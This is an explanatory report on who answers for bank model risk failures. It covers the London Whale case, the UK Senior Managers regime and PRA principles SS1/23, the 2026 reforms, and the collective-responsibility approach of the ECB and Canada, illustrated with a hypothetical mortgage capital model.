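# Who answers for model risk in banks: named executives, boards and the lessons for AI developers

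## Model risk and the people who could answer for it

Banks use models in much of their daily business. A model is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, forecasts or classifications that people use in decisions. A mortgage lender's model might estimate the chance that a borrower stops paying within a year. Other models flag card payments that look fraudulent, or estimate how much a trading desk could lose in a day. Some banks also have their supervisor's permission to use their own "internal models" to calculate how much capital they must hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders and takes losses before depositors do, so an internal model that underestimates risk leaves the bank with less protection against losses than it needs.

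Model risk is the chance of harm from a model that is wrong or misused. Banks control it through model risk management (MRM), which comprises the policies, inventory, testing, approval and monitoring for their models. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee the soundness of banks, ask for broadly similar work across countries but disagree about who should answer when that work fails.

### How a model goes wrong

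Supervisors differ on what counts as a model, which determines what a bank has to control. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other federal regulators in April 2026, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software that applies no such theory. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, apply to every type of model that informs business decisions, whether the bank built it or bought it.

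The mortgage model can fail in several ways. Its design can be wrong, since the developer may have treated each default as an independent event, when a recession pushes thousands of households into arrears together. The data can be poor, for instance because the records cover only years of rising house prices, when a borrower in trouble could sell up and repay. A programmer can make a mistake when coding a formula that everyone agrees on. The bank can also misuse a sound model, for example by applying one built for salaried homeowners to landlords. The US agencies single out this kind of misuse, warning that even a sound model with accurate output carries high model risk if people misapply it. The type of failure affects who looks responsible. A coding error points towards the people who built and checked the model, and misuse towards the business that relied on it.

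How much a model's failure matters depends on how the bank uses its output. The US agencies separate a model's inherent risk, which comes from its assumptions, complexity and data, from its "materiality", which depends on its purpose and its exposure (how much business relies on it). If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than keep it on a list and monitor its performance. Someone at the bank has to make that judgement. The agencies also want banks to consider risk in aggregate, because models that share data or assumptions can fail at the same time. The owner of a single model can't easily see this risk, which is one reason responsibility tends to move towards the top of the bank.

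### Who handles a model

A developer chooses the data and the method and writes the code. The US agencies stress that this work is not purely technical, because the developer's judgement shapes the assumptions. The model owner, often the head of the business line that needs the model, is the person or unit responsible for its development, use and performance. Users act on the output by approving loans, setting prices or reporting capital figures.

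A validator checks the model independently of the people who built it. Under the US guidance, the validator checks whether the design is sound, whether the model's outputs matched what later happened, and whether the model keeps performing as conditions change. Validation normally comes before first use, though the agencies accept that a bank with an urgent need may start early if it puts limits on the model or watches it more closely. The agencies call the wider aim "effective challenge", which takes expertise, independence and enough standing inside the bank to get something changed.

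The chief risk officer runs the bank's risk function, which commonly includes validation and the overall MRM framework. Internal audit judges whether the bank's MRM practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, without repeating the validators' work. The board sees only a summary of this work, usually through a risk committee, and executives choose what to send to that committee.

### Four meanings of accountability, and two kinds of text

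People use "accountability" to mean at least four things. It can mean doing the task, as the developer does when writing the code. It can mean having authority over the task, as whoever can approve the model, restrict it or switch it off does. It can mean having to explain to the board or a supervisor what happened. It can also mean being liable to a penalty, such as a fine, a ban or the loss of a bonus.

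One person may understand a model, have authority over it, have to explain its failure and face a penalty for it, but in a large bank these roles are usually split among several people. A validator who objected to a model may have to explain its failure despite having had no power to prevent it. A chief executive has authority over every model in the bank but has probably never examined one. Much of the argument between supervisors is about who should have to explain a failure and who should be exposed to a penalty. Under personal accountability, an identified individual must explain the failure, and a regulator can penalise that individual for it. Under collective responsibility, the board or senior management (the executives who run the bank day to day) answers as a body, and penalties usually fall on the bank.

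The force of any such arrangement also depends on whether it is created by a binding rule or by supervisory guidance. A regulator can impose a penalty simply because a bank has broken a binding rule. Guidance describes what the supervisor regards as good practice, and departing from it does not in itself break the law. The US agencies are more explicit about this than most. They state in their 2026 guidance that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. Under a footnote, however, they can still take action if weak control of models leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". Guidance can therefore matter a good deal after something has gone wrong, even though nobody can enforce it beforehand.

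### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The trades came from the London office of its Chief Investment Office (CIO), the unit that invested the bank's spare deposits. Other traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, who placed many of the trades, the London Whale because the positions were so large. The CIO managed $350 billion, almost double the bank's equity (Metrick 2019, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale D*), but the bank's own task force later concluded that senior management had looked less closely at the CIO's risk controls than at those of the businesses that served clients.

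The model at the centre of the case calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level, losses should exceed $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. Banks set limits on VaR, so a lower figure lets traders take more risk. According to a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the CIO exceeded its VaR limit in January 2012. At the end of that month it switched to a new VaR model that its own staff had developed, and its reported VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not cut their positions.

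Part of the drop came from an error in a spreadsheet formula, which the bank's task force found, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported. The formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, a finding that Forensic Legibility's *Case 088* also relays. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the result was half what it should have been. For example, if a rate moves from 4 to 6, the change is 2 and the average is 5, so the relative move is 0.4. Dividing by the sum, 10, gives 0.2. The Senate investigators also said the error muted volatility by a factor of two.

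The bank's model reviewers approved the new model, although they had noticed that the calculation ran on spreadsheets and that staff moved data between them by hand. The trade then grew while the bank's books appeared to show it reducing risk, according to Fortune's *Why JPMorgan's London Whale was set free* (2013). In May 2012 the bank went back to the older model. The losses came from the credit positions rather than the faulty formula, and better arithmetic might not have stopped the traders. But the formula weakened a limit that should have prompted a discussion in January.

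Most of the penalties fell on the bank itself. In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to four regulators. According to Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan agrees to pay $920 million for London Whale loss*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, imposed $300 million, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) £137.6 million, and the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $200 million each. The SEC's case concerned valuation and disclosure rather than the VaR model. The SEC's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013) says senior managers knew by late April 2012 that the bank's investment banking arm used more conservative prices for the same kind of derivatives. Those prices would have added about $750 million to the CIO's first-quarter losses. The managers did not properly inform the board's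 audit committee before the bank filed its results. This complicates the case for holding the board responsible, because these directors lacked facts that executives already had.

US prosecutors charged two of Iksil's colleagues, Javier Martin-Artajo and Julien Grout, with hiding the losses, while Iksil cooperated and faced no charges. In July 2017 the prosecutors dropped the case because they no longer believed they could rely on Iksil's testimony, Stempel reported for Reuters in *U.S. to drop criminal charges in 'London Whale' case* (2017). The SEC then dropped its civil case, the last US action against the traders, according to Fox Business' *SEC to Drop Civil Charges Against Ex-J.P. Morgan 'London Whale' Traders*.

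The UK's FCA did fine one person, Achilles Macris, who had headed the CIO's international arm. Its *Final Notice* (2016) records a penalty of £792,900, after a 30% discount for settling. Macris was an "approved person" under the UK regime of the time, so he had a personal duty to be open with the regulator. The FCA found that he had failed in that duty for about a month in the spring of 2012. The duty was binding and the FCA could enforce it against him by name, but it had nothing to do with the design, coding or approval of the VaR model.

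JPMorgan also replaced the CIO managers responsible for the losses and took back as much pay as it could from those most immediately involved. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing to investors, records the board's view that its chairman and chief executive, Jamie Dimon, "bears ultimate responsibility" for the failures. The board halved his pay for the year, from $23 million to $11.5 million, and delayed the vesting of some share options for up to 18 months. In the same filing, it praised his leadership in a year of record profit. The board also approved changes to its own oversight, including more systematic reports to its risk committee on significant model risk and on how the bank approves models.

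The bank's review found nothing to suggest that practices in 2012 fell below the standard required of directors. In Fortune's *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (2013), Harvey Pitt, a former SEC chairman, doubted that a review directed by JPMorgan employees could be unbiased. He thought it should have established how the bank's protective risk models came to be dismantled. The risk officers who had signed off on the model change were closest to that question, and Fortune noted that none of them was among those charged.

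### An invented case: the mortgage model

It is hard to tell from the London Whale case who should answer for a model, because it involved bad trades and doubtful prices as well as a bad model. A simpler, hypothetical case isolates the model.

A UK bank has £40 billion of mortgages and uses an internal model to set the capital behind them. The model's estimates of default produce an average risk weight of 10%. The risk weight is a percentage that scales the loans by how risky they are, so the bank has £4 billion of risk-weighted loans. It must hold capital equal to 10% of that figure, which is £400 million. The correct risk weight is 20%, which would require £800 million, so the bank is £400 million short for 18 months. No borrower or depositor loses anything in that time, but the bank would have entered a recession with half the capital it needed for these loans.

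The error arose because the developers fitted the model to data from years when house prices rose and few people lost their jobs. A validator spotted this and logged a warning six months after the error began, a year before the bank discovered the shortfall. The model owner's team closed the warning as low priority, and the monthly risk report to executives listed only high-priority items.

Three people might have to answer for the dismissed warning. The model owner was responsible for the model and led the team that dismissed it. The chief risk officer never saw the warning, but ran the system that let a business line close a validator's objection and keep it out of the monthly report. The chair of the board risk committee could not ask about a warning that never reached the committee, but could have asked how the bank decided what to leave out of its reports.

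In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects each bank to make an identified senior executive responsible for its overall model risk management framework, and that executive can be called to account for it. In the euro area and Canada, supervisors look mainly to the board and senior management together. Since April 2026, US federal regulators have largely let each bank decide who is responsible.

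## The United Kingdom: an identified executive answers

The UK made senior bankers personally accountable several years before it applied the idea to models. In 2012, after regulators fined Barclays for trying to manipulate LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate used in loans and derivatives worldwide, Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, chaired by the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie. Its final report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), found that top bankers had avoided accountability for failures on their watch by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making".

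A banker can plead ignorance, meaning that nobody passed on the bad news, or collective decision-making, meaning that a committee made the decision and no single member is to blame. Either plea can be true, since large banks filter information on its way up and settle many important matters in committee. The Commission complained that these pleas protected even the people whose job was to know and to decide. It also thought little of the approved persons regime, under which the FCA later fined Achilles Macris, because in practice the regime mostly vetted people before they started a job. The Commission wanted banks to assign their important responsibilities to individuals in advance, so that nobody could argue afterwards about who had been in charge.

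Parliament legislated for the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) at the end of 2013, and it has applied to banks since March 2016. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government put detailed requirements into statute because confidence in the oversight of the industry was low after the financial crisis.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also expects stronger accountability to draw senior managers and boards more closely into managing model risk before a failure occurs. An executive who will have to explain a bad model has a reason to read the validators' report on it. This prediction about behaviour is independent of the Commission's point about who answers after a failure.

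### How the regime works

The regime starts from a list of jobs, which the regulators call senior management functions (SMFs). The list in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) includes executive jobs, such as chief executive (SMF1), chief finance (SMF2) and chief risk (SMF4). It also includes oversight jobs, such as chair of the board (SMF9) and chair of its risk committee (SMF10). Ordinary non-executive directors are not on the list, though some of the conduct rules apply to them.

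The head of a business line is also on the list (SMF6) if the line has assets of at least £10 billion and brings in more than 20% of the revenue of the bank or its group. Someone who reports to that head cannot hold the same function, even if they own many models. Two people of equal rank may share a function, for example as co-heads of a division, but each is then accountable for all of it.

Before anyone takes up one of these jobs, the bank must satisfy itself that they are fit and proper, and a regulator must then approve them. For the jobs that matter most to a bank's soundness, that regulator is the PRA, which needs the FCA's consent. The PRA considers the candidate's honesty, competence and financial soundness. The bank must also seek references covering the past six years, because the PRA wants to stop banks from "recycling" people with poor records.

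Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which records what that person answers for. Some of these responsibilities come from a list in the PRA's rulebook that every bank must assign, such as the integrity of its financial information. The bank adds any business areas that the list misses and any further tasks, including those that the PRA expects it to give to a senior manager under a supervisory statement. Responsibility for model risk is one of those tasks. The PRA suggests a limit of 300 words on each responsibility and objects to statements that read like generic job descriptions.

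The bank then draws up a responsibilities map, which combines the statements with reporting lines and the remits of the board's committees. The map should show gaps and overlaps. If the finance chief and the chief risk officer share a responsibility, for example, the bank has to explain in the map why they share it and what each of them does. Under the PRA's guidance, banks should use the statements and the map when they plan successions or review how the bank is run, and not treat them simply as forms for the regulator.

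Conduct rules also require senior managers, and many staff below them, to act with integrity, use due skill and care, and be open with regulators. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively and ensure that it complies with the rules. When they delegate, they must choose a suitable person and oversee the work. The PRA accepts that managers are unlikely to be experts in every part of a complex bank, but it expects them to understand the risks. If staff give an implausible explanation for unusually high profits, the manager should test it. A person breaches a conduct rule only if they are personally culpable, meaning that they acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard.

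The "certification" in the regime's name applies to staff below this level whose work could significantly harm the bank or its customers. The bank checks every year that they are fit for the job and gives each of them a certificate. They do not need the regulators' approval.

### What the regulator has to prove

A senior manager does not automatically answer for everything that goes wrong in their area. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 contains a "duty of responsibility", under which the PRA can find someone guilty of misconduct if four things are true:

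1. The person is or was a senior manager at the bank.
2. The bank broke a relevant legal requirement.
3. At the time, the person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
4. The person did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in that position to prevent the breach or stop it.

The PRA has to show all of this. The bank's breach need not be serious, but the PRA must also be satisfied that action against an individual is appropriate, and it can consider seriousness when deciding that. A statement of responsibilities is useful but not conclusive evidence of who managed what. The PRA can also consider what an executive ran in practice, even if the statement omits it.

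Most of the argument in a contested case is likely to be about whether the manager took reasonable steps. The PRA compares what the manager did with what someone in the same post could have done at the time, and it says it does not intend to judge with hindsight. It considers what the manager knew and what a person in that post ought to have known, so a manager who never asked for information may be in as much trouble as one who received it and did nothing. The PRA also considers how long the manager had been in post, what the handover was like, and whether they monitored the people they delegated to. It may ask for board minutes, emails and telephone recordings.

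The duty also applies to collective decisions. The PRA considers the regime compatible with boards that decide together, and holds each senior manager to account for their own contribution. A board's decision does not become one director's fault, but a director on the SMF list can still be questioned about a decision the whole board voted on.

The Commission had recommended a tougher test, under which the senior manager responsible would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps once a bank had broken a rule. Parliament enacted this reversal of the burden of proof in 2013, but it never took effect. In October 2015 the Treasury announced that it would extend the regime to the rest of the financial sector, and it thought a reversed burden would be disproportionate for the many thousands of small firms this included. Lawyers had also questioned whether presuming a manager's guilt was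 compatible with the right to a fair trial. Parliament replaced the reversed burden with the present duty in 2016. Andrew Bailey, who ran the PRA at the time, described the change as one of process, not substance.

That is probably right where the records are good, since both sides would be arguing over the same minutes and emails, but it is less convincing where records are sparse. If nobody could establish whether an executive ever questioned a report, the executive would lose under the Commission's version, having failed to show that they took reasonable steps, whereas the PRA would lose under the present law. The Commission's version would have given executives a strong reason to keep evidence of their own diligence, which might have led to better oversight or just more paperwork.

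### Attaching model risk to a name

In May 2023 the PRA brought model risk into this system through its principles for banks (SS1/23), which took effect in May 2024. Some banks were already familiar with senior sign-off. Under the PRA's older guidance on credit risk models (SS11/13), a senior manager was expected to attest in writing every year that the bank's internal models met the rules, or that the bank had a credible plan to fix those that did not. In 2018 the PRA also published principles for banks' stress-test models, which estimate losses in a severe downturn. SS1/23 is broader than either, but banks must still give any attestations they gave before.

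Under Principle 2.1, the PRA expects the board to establish the MRM framework and set a "model risk appetite", meaning how much model risk, and of what kind, the bank will accept. The appetite should include limits on the use of models and a tolerance for errors. For the mortgage model, a board might require action if actual defaults exceed the forecast by more than a tenth. The board should also receive regular reports on significant model risks and challenge the output of the most important models. To challenge a model's output, directors need to know the conditions under which the model works, such as the range of house prices in the data used to build it.

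Principle 2.2 adds the individual. The bank should identify the SMF holder best placed to take overall responsibility for the MRM framework, and that holder should be the most senior person responsible for the risks that come from the bank's models. The bank should then record this in the person's statement of responsibilities. The PRA suggests seven duties for the role:

- setting the policies and procedures that put the framework into practice, and ensuring that staff comply with them
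- assigning roles and responsibilities
- ensuring effective challenge
- ensuring independent validation
- evaluating model results and the reports of validators and internal auditors
- acting promptly when necessary to keep the bank's total model risk within the board's appetite
- securing enough resources, sound data and systems, and effective controls and testing

These duties concern whether other people build and check models properly, and whether anyone listens to those people. At least once a year, the bank assesses its own practices against the principles. If it finds shortcomings, the executive should ensure that there is a plan to fix them and that each action has an owner. The board sees the findings and the plan. The PRA does not expect to receive them routinely, but the bank must be able to produce them if asked.

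People below the executive are responsible for individual models. The model owner must place the model in the right tier of the bank's ranking by importance and complexity, and make sure it gets the validation that tier requires. The owner also monitors performance against the limits the board approved. Developers are responsible for testing the model to the bank's standards, and users for applying it to its intended purpose and allowing for its known weaknesses. The board and senior management remain responsible for the risk even when the bank buys a model from a supplier.

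### What the banks objected to

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023) discusses the 26 responses the regulator received to its draft. Respondents welcomed having one accountable individual and agreed that the chief risk officer was likely to be the best choice. But they thought that the list of duties was too prescriptive, and that it mixed up two groups that banks try to keep separate: the business units that take risks and own the models (the first line of defence) and the risk staff who check them (the second line). An executive who had to both run and check the models would be checking their own work.

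The PRA redrafted Principle 2.2 in response. The final text makes the executive responsible for the framework, its implementation and its upkeep, while model owners, developers and users remain responsible for individual models. Banks may appoint more than one SMF holder. The executive may also delegate duties, but the PRA says that whoever holds the role remains accountable for the whole framework.

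Allowing several people to hold the role can make it unclear who is responsible. A bank might sensibly split the role between the chief risk officer and the head of a business line, because both have real power over models. But if each could reasonably have thought that the other was dealing with a problem, the bank would have recreated the confusion that the Commission complained about. The general rule that people who share a function are each accountable for all of it reduces this danger but does not remove it, because the PRA may consider how they divided the work when it decides whether each took reasonable steps.

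Respondents also objected that the PRA was placing unrealistic obligations on boards and would raise model risk to a higher level than other risks. The PRA mostly clarified its expectations rather than relaxing them. A board may work through its risk committee and let senior management run the framework, but it is still ultimately responsible. Directors need a general understanding of model risk and must be able to challenge executives. So the UK has made a named executive responsible in addition to the board.

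A less noticed change concerned how banks escalate problems, that is, pass them up to people with more authority. The draft had set out this process in some detail. Respondents found it too prescriptive, and one said that senior staff already decided such cases individually. The PRA removed three clauses and left the process to each bank. A fair argument for this is that a small lender and a global bank need different procedures. It also means that the named executive answers for an escalation process that the bank largely designs for itself.

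### What the guidance leaves out

Because SS1/23 is guidance, departing from it is not enough to trigger the duty of responsibility. The PRA would first have to find that the bank had breached a binding requirement, such as the capital rules or the PRA's general rule that a firm must have effective risk strategies and risk management systems. It could use SS1/23 to show what good practice looked like. An executive who ran a poor framework at a bank that broke no rule could expect difficult questions from supervisors, but not a penalty under this duty.

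The guidance also covers only banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The PRA first proposed to apply the principles to all UK banks, with lighter treatment for simpler ones, but it narrowed the scope because it had not finished defining which banks counted as simple. A lender that uses the regulator's standard formula for capital is therefore outside the guidance, even if it approves every loan with a complicated model. Banks outside the scope may follow the principles and must still manage model risk, but the PRA does not expect them to name an executive for it under SS1/23. The guidance does not apply to UK branches of foreign banks.

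Making the executive answer for the framework, rather than for each model, is more debatable. A large bank has too many models for one executive to know them all, and holding one person liable for each error would mostly punish bad luck, whereas an executive can control the framework. But a model can go badly wrong under a framework that looks sound on paper. The person with the clearest personal duty may then have done nothing unreasonable, and the people closer to the error may hold no SMF.

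### The mortgage model under UK rules

In the invented case from the previous section, a bank was £400 million short of capital for 18 months. Six months in, a validator raised a warning, which the model owner's team closed as low priority. The bank uses an internal model, so SS1/23 applies. We assume the bank has made its chief risk officer responsible for the MRM framework and recorded this in the officer's statement of responsibilities.

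If the PRA investigated the chief risk officer, it would have little trouble establishing the first three parts of the test. The officer holds an SMF. The shortfall gives the PRA a good chance of showing that the bank broke the capital rules, whatever the status of SS1/23. And the officer ran the framework that let a business line close a validator's objection and keep it out of the monthly report to executives.

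The case would depend on whether the chief risk officer had taken reasonable steps. The officer did not know about the warning, so the PRA would ask whether someone in that post ought to have known, or at least to have noticed that such warnings could disappear. The PRA would have a reasonable case if the monthly report had listed only high-priority items for years and the officer had never asked who set the priorities or how many objections the business had closed. Its case would be much weaker if the officer had asked internal audit to test a sample of closed objections and the auditors had missed this one. An officer who had arrived a few weeks before the validator logged the warning could fairly point to that as well.

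The PRA might also treat the two periods differently. For the first six months, nobody at the bank had spotted the error, so the PRA would ask whether the officer had arranged adequate validation early enough. For the following year, the bank had the warning in its records. Under SS1/23, banks should keep outstanding validation findings in their model inventory, and whoever approves a model should ensure that staff act on the validators' recommendations. Closing an objection without acting on it would be hard to reconcile with either expectation.

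The model owner's accountability to regulators depends on rank. The mortgage business has £40 billion of assets, well above the £10 billion threshold. If it also brings in more than a fifth of the bank's revenue, its head holds SMF6 and would face the same four-part test for the business's own failings. If the model owner is that head, the PRA can pursue the person whose team dismissed the warning. If the owner works two levels down, the duty of responsibility does not apply to them. A regulator would have to rely on the conduct rules, for instance by arguing that the owner failed to use due skill and care, and the bank could take its own disciplinary action.

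The chair of the board risk committee holds SMF10, so the duty also applies to the chair, but covers fewer responsibilities. The PRA gives a similar example, in which a business unit repeatedly breaches its risk limits, makes a large loss and leaves the bank short of capital. The PRA would look primarily at the executives, including the head of the business and the chief risk officer. If the board or the risk committee had been told of the breaches, it might also ask whether the directors had discussed them. The warning about the mortgage model never reached the committee, so the chair is fairly safe, unless the committee had accepted reports that plainly left out information that boards should expect under SS1/23.

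So the PRA knows from the start whom to question, and the chief risk officer cannot say that model risk was somebody else's job. This addresses much of the Commission's complaint. It does not guarantee that anyone will be penalised, and on some versions of the facts nobody should be.

### The reforms of 2026

The government and both regulators aim to cut the burden of the regime by 50% while keeping individuals accountable. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the government announced a joint review in December 2022, and all three bodies consulted on changes in July 2025. They published the results on 22 April 2026.

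The regulators made the first changes under their existing powers, and most took effect on 24 April. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS12/26* (2026) relaxed the "12-week rule", which lets a stand-in cover an unexpected or temporary vacancy without approval. The bank now only has to submit a complete application within the 12 weeks, whereas previously the regulators had to decide on it in that time. In return, the senior manager conduct rules apply to the stand-in, which one respondent thought unfair to someone new to a job. The PRA replied that it already takes time in post into account. Its median time to decide on a senior manager application also fell from 62 days to 28 in a year.

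Banks now have up to six months to send the regulator a new statement of responsibilities after a significant change, although they should document the change internally as soon as practicable. This modest relaxation means the regulator's copy may be out of date when something fails. A bank that moved model risk from one executive to another in January might not send the PRA a new statement until July. In a dispute about events in March, everyone would have to rely on the bank's internal records.

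The larger changes need an Act of Parliament. HM Treasury plans to repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities so that the regulators can set the requirements in their own rulebooks. Most of the 58 respondents to its consultation supported this. Supporters argued that the law forces banks to update documents for minor or temporary changes without making anyone more accountable. Some respondents said the statutory requirements stop responsibilities from becoming diluted inside a bank. The plan would keep the statements but let the regulators tighten or loosen the requirements for them without going back to Parliament.

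The Treasury also wants to let banks appoint some senior managers without prior approval from the regulators. The bank would vet the candidate and notify the regulator, and the person would still be a senior manager with the same duties. Supporters expect faster hiring. A minority of respondents feared that a bank's parent company might press it to accept someone unsuitable, and that the regulators would lose the chance to object in advance. Several firms also reported that the UK's emphasis on individual accountability puts off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. This may be a drawback of the regime, but some reluctance is also to be expected if executives take their accountability seriously.

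The Treasury promised legislation, and the Financial Services and Markets Bill started in the House of Lords. According to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), the Bill reached the Commons on 15 September 2026. In late November the current version was still the text the Lords had sent, and the Bill had not become law.

Without waiting for the legislation to pass, the regulators opened a second consultation on 22 October 2026 on how they would use the new freedom. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents the consultation as a way to support growth. The main proposal is to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), though firms would still have to check that these staff are competent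 and suitable. The FCA estimates that the whole package would cut firms' annual compliance costs by £229.9 million, or about 53%, after one-off costs of £61.7 million.

For model risk, ending certification may matter more than the changes to the rules for senior managers. The duty of responsibility would still apply to all senior managers, including those a bank appoints by notification, so a chief risk officer would face the same test as before. But a model owner who is not a senior manager may well be certified, and the annual certificate is one of the few points at which the bank must record that such a person is fit for the job. Several respondents to the Treasury thought the certificate had become a formality, in which case removing it would change little.

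The FCA accepts that less oversight could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. It relies on firms' continuing duties and senior managers' accountability to make up for this. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings that replacing approval with notification could let in "bad apples". The consultation closes on 22 January 2027. The FCA expects to settle its rules in the first half of that year and proposes to bring them in during the second half, if Parliament has passed the Bill.

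## The euro area and Canada: the board and senior management answer together

Supervisors in the euro area and Canada ask banks for much the same work on models as the PRA does, while holding the board and senior management responsible together. The UK also regards the board as ultimately responsible, but it expects banks to make one executive responsible for the whole framework as well. The euro area and Canada have both begun to move towards the British position by asking banks to record what each senior person is responsible for.

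### The case for answering together

A large bank's model rarely belongs to one department. In the invented mortgage case, the lending business would supply the loan records, a risk team would fit the model to them, technology staff would run it and the finance department would report the capital figure. If the records are poor, the chief risk officer can complain, but usually can't make the head of mortgages pay for better ones. The chief executive or the executives as a group must settle disputes between executives of equal rank.

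Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), recently revised its guidance on model risk. Some respondents asked whether the people who develop a model should also be responsible for coding it into the bank's live systems. In the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23*, OSFI declined to assign the job to anyone in particular, replying that putting a model into use takes collaboration among developers, owners, users and technology teams.

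Company law also favours collective responsibility. Under German law, the members of a company's management board run the company jointly unless its own rules provide otherwise, and those rules cannot let one member overrule the majority. Under Canada's Bank Act, the directors manage the bank or supervise its management. A regulator that singles out one member for a decision of the whole body departs from that principle. Under the PRA's approach, each senior manager answers for their own contribution, but if twelve directors approve a paper after ten minutes' discussion, it may be hard to tell what any of them contributed.

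The third argument is that naming one executive can make the others less careful. Once a bank has recorded that the chief risk officer is responsible for model risk, the chief financial officer has a reason to treat a doubtful capital figure as the risk officer's problem, and directors with a long agenda may do the same. If they all had to approve the model, each would have some reason to read the paper on it and ask questions.

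Collective responsibility can also have the opposite effect, since each member of a group may assume that somebody else has read the paper. The UK's parliamentary commission complained of this when it found senior bankers hiding behind collective decisions. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task. Collective responsibility works best for decisions that a group takes at a meeting, such as approving a model, because everyone present has the same paper and can object. It works less well for events between meetings. In the mortgage case, the model owner's team closed the validator's warning, so it never came to the executives for a vote. A collective system therefore relies heavily on rules about what must be brought to the group.

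### What euro-area executives must approve

The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the euro area's largest banks directly since 2014. These banks need its permission to use an internal model to calculate capital. In June 2024, they used internal models to calculate about 60% of their risk-weighted credit exposures, according to the ECB (2025).

The main duties come from the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, which binds banks directly. Article 189 covers "rating systems", the models and processes a bank uses to grade borrowers and estimate its losses on them. Both senior management and the management body, or a committee it designates, must approve all material aspects of these systems.

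The ECB (2026) explains how it reads this and other rules in its guide to internal models. It revised the guide in July 2025 and amended it in June 2026, when it removed the material on how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw before defaulting. Executives' duties did not change. That month the ECB (2026) also stressed that its guides are not binding and create no new obligations. The ECB's position still has a firmer legal basis than the PRA's principles for banks, because the regulation contains the duty to approve and the guide only interprets it.

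In EU law generally, "management body" means a bank's whole governing body, including the directors who only supervise. In its guide, the ECB uses the term only for the executive members. At a German bank, which has separate management and supervisory boards, that means the management board. So when the ECB asks the management body to approve a model, it is asking the bank's most senior executives, not the non-executive directors people usually mean by "the board".

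Senior management is the level or levels immediately below the management body, with a clearly defined responsibility for internal models. These managers report to the management body or supply the information it needs. The ECB expects a bank to be able to identify the individuals in this group and to document the roles and responsibilities of each person in the management body, so a supervisor can find out who did what even within a collective system.

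The ECB expects both the management body and senior management to approve at least the risk policies that could materially affect the bank's rating systems, and its plans in case an outside supplier of model work ceases to operate. The bank should record each approval. If the management body delegates decisions to a committee, it should define the committee's tasks and authority, and one of its members should chair the committee. If the management body and senior management meet together, senior management should approve the material beforehand and then present it, so that the two approvals stay separate.

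Senior managers must also tell the management body about material changes to established policies and exceptions from them. As in the UK, much depends on the bank's own definitions. The bank decides what counts as material, but the ECB expects it to have a written policy on this and to explain any use of expert judgement.

### Understanding and oversight

Article 189 requires the people who approve a bank's rating systems to understand them. The management body must have a general understanding, and senior management must have a good understanding of how the systems are designed and operate. The ECB wants evidence of how the bank achieves this, such as workshops or training on models, and does not accept that routine reports alone are enough for executives. It looks for a balance between the management body's collective knowledge and each member's own. Members can therefore specialise to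 some extent, but a bank could not rely on a single executive to understand the models for the rest.

The ECB sees the ability to debate and challenge the models as one result of this understanding, and considers it best practice to show the debate in the minutes. The main weakness of collective responsibility is that nobody can later establish who asked what. Minutes help with this, though they are also fairly easy to produce for show.

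The reports to both levels should cover how material each rating system is, its strengths and limitations, and the bank's progress on any action that validators or auditors have called for. They should also compare actual defaults with the model's estimates. For material systems, senior management should see that comparison more than once a year, because it has to continually ensure that the systems work. Reports to the management body can be shorter and less frequent, but both levels should receive an overview of each rating system's validation results at least once a year. Both must also learn of the deficiencies that validators find.

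The ECB expects a bank's credit risk control unit to address the deficiencies that validators identify. The regulation requires banks to have this unit, which is responsible for the performance and upkeep of the rating systems. It must be independent of the staff and managers who make and renew loans, and must report directly to senior management. In large and complex banks, validators and developers should be in separate units that report to different members of senior management.

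### Whether an application is ready

The ECB's July 2025 revision introduced expectations about who is responsible for a model's state when a bank applies for permission to use it. The management body and senior management are both responsible for the quality of the application, and for submitting it and putting the model into use on the agreed dates. They should leave validators and auditors enough time to look for faults.

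A bank should apply only after it has made all the changes needed to fix the model's deficiencies. The ECB will regard an application as unready if the bank's own validators or auditors have judged the model materially non-compliant. At a minimum, it considers this to be the case if one of three things is true:

- a material deficiency remains
- the smaller deficiencies that remain are material in number
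- the bank has not implemented the model properly in its systems

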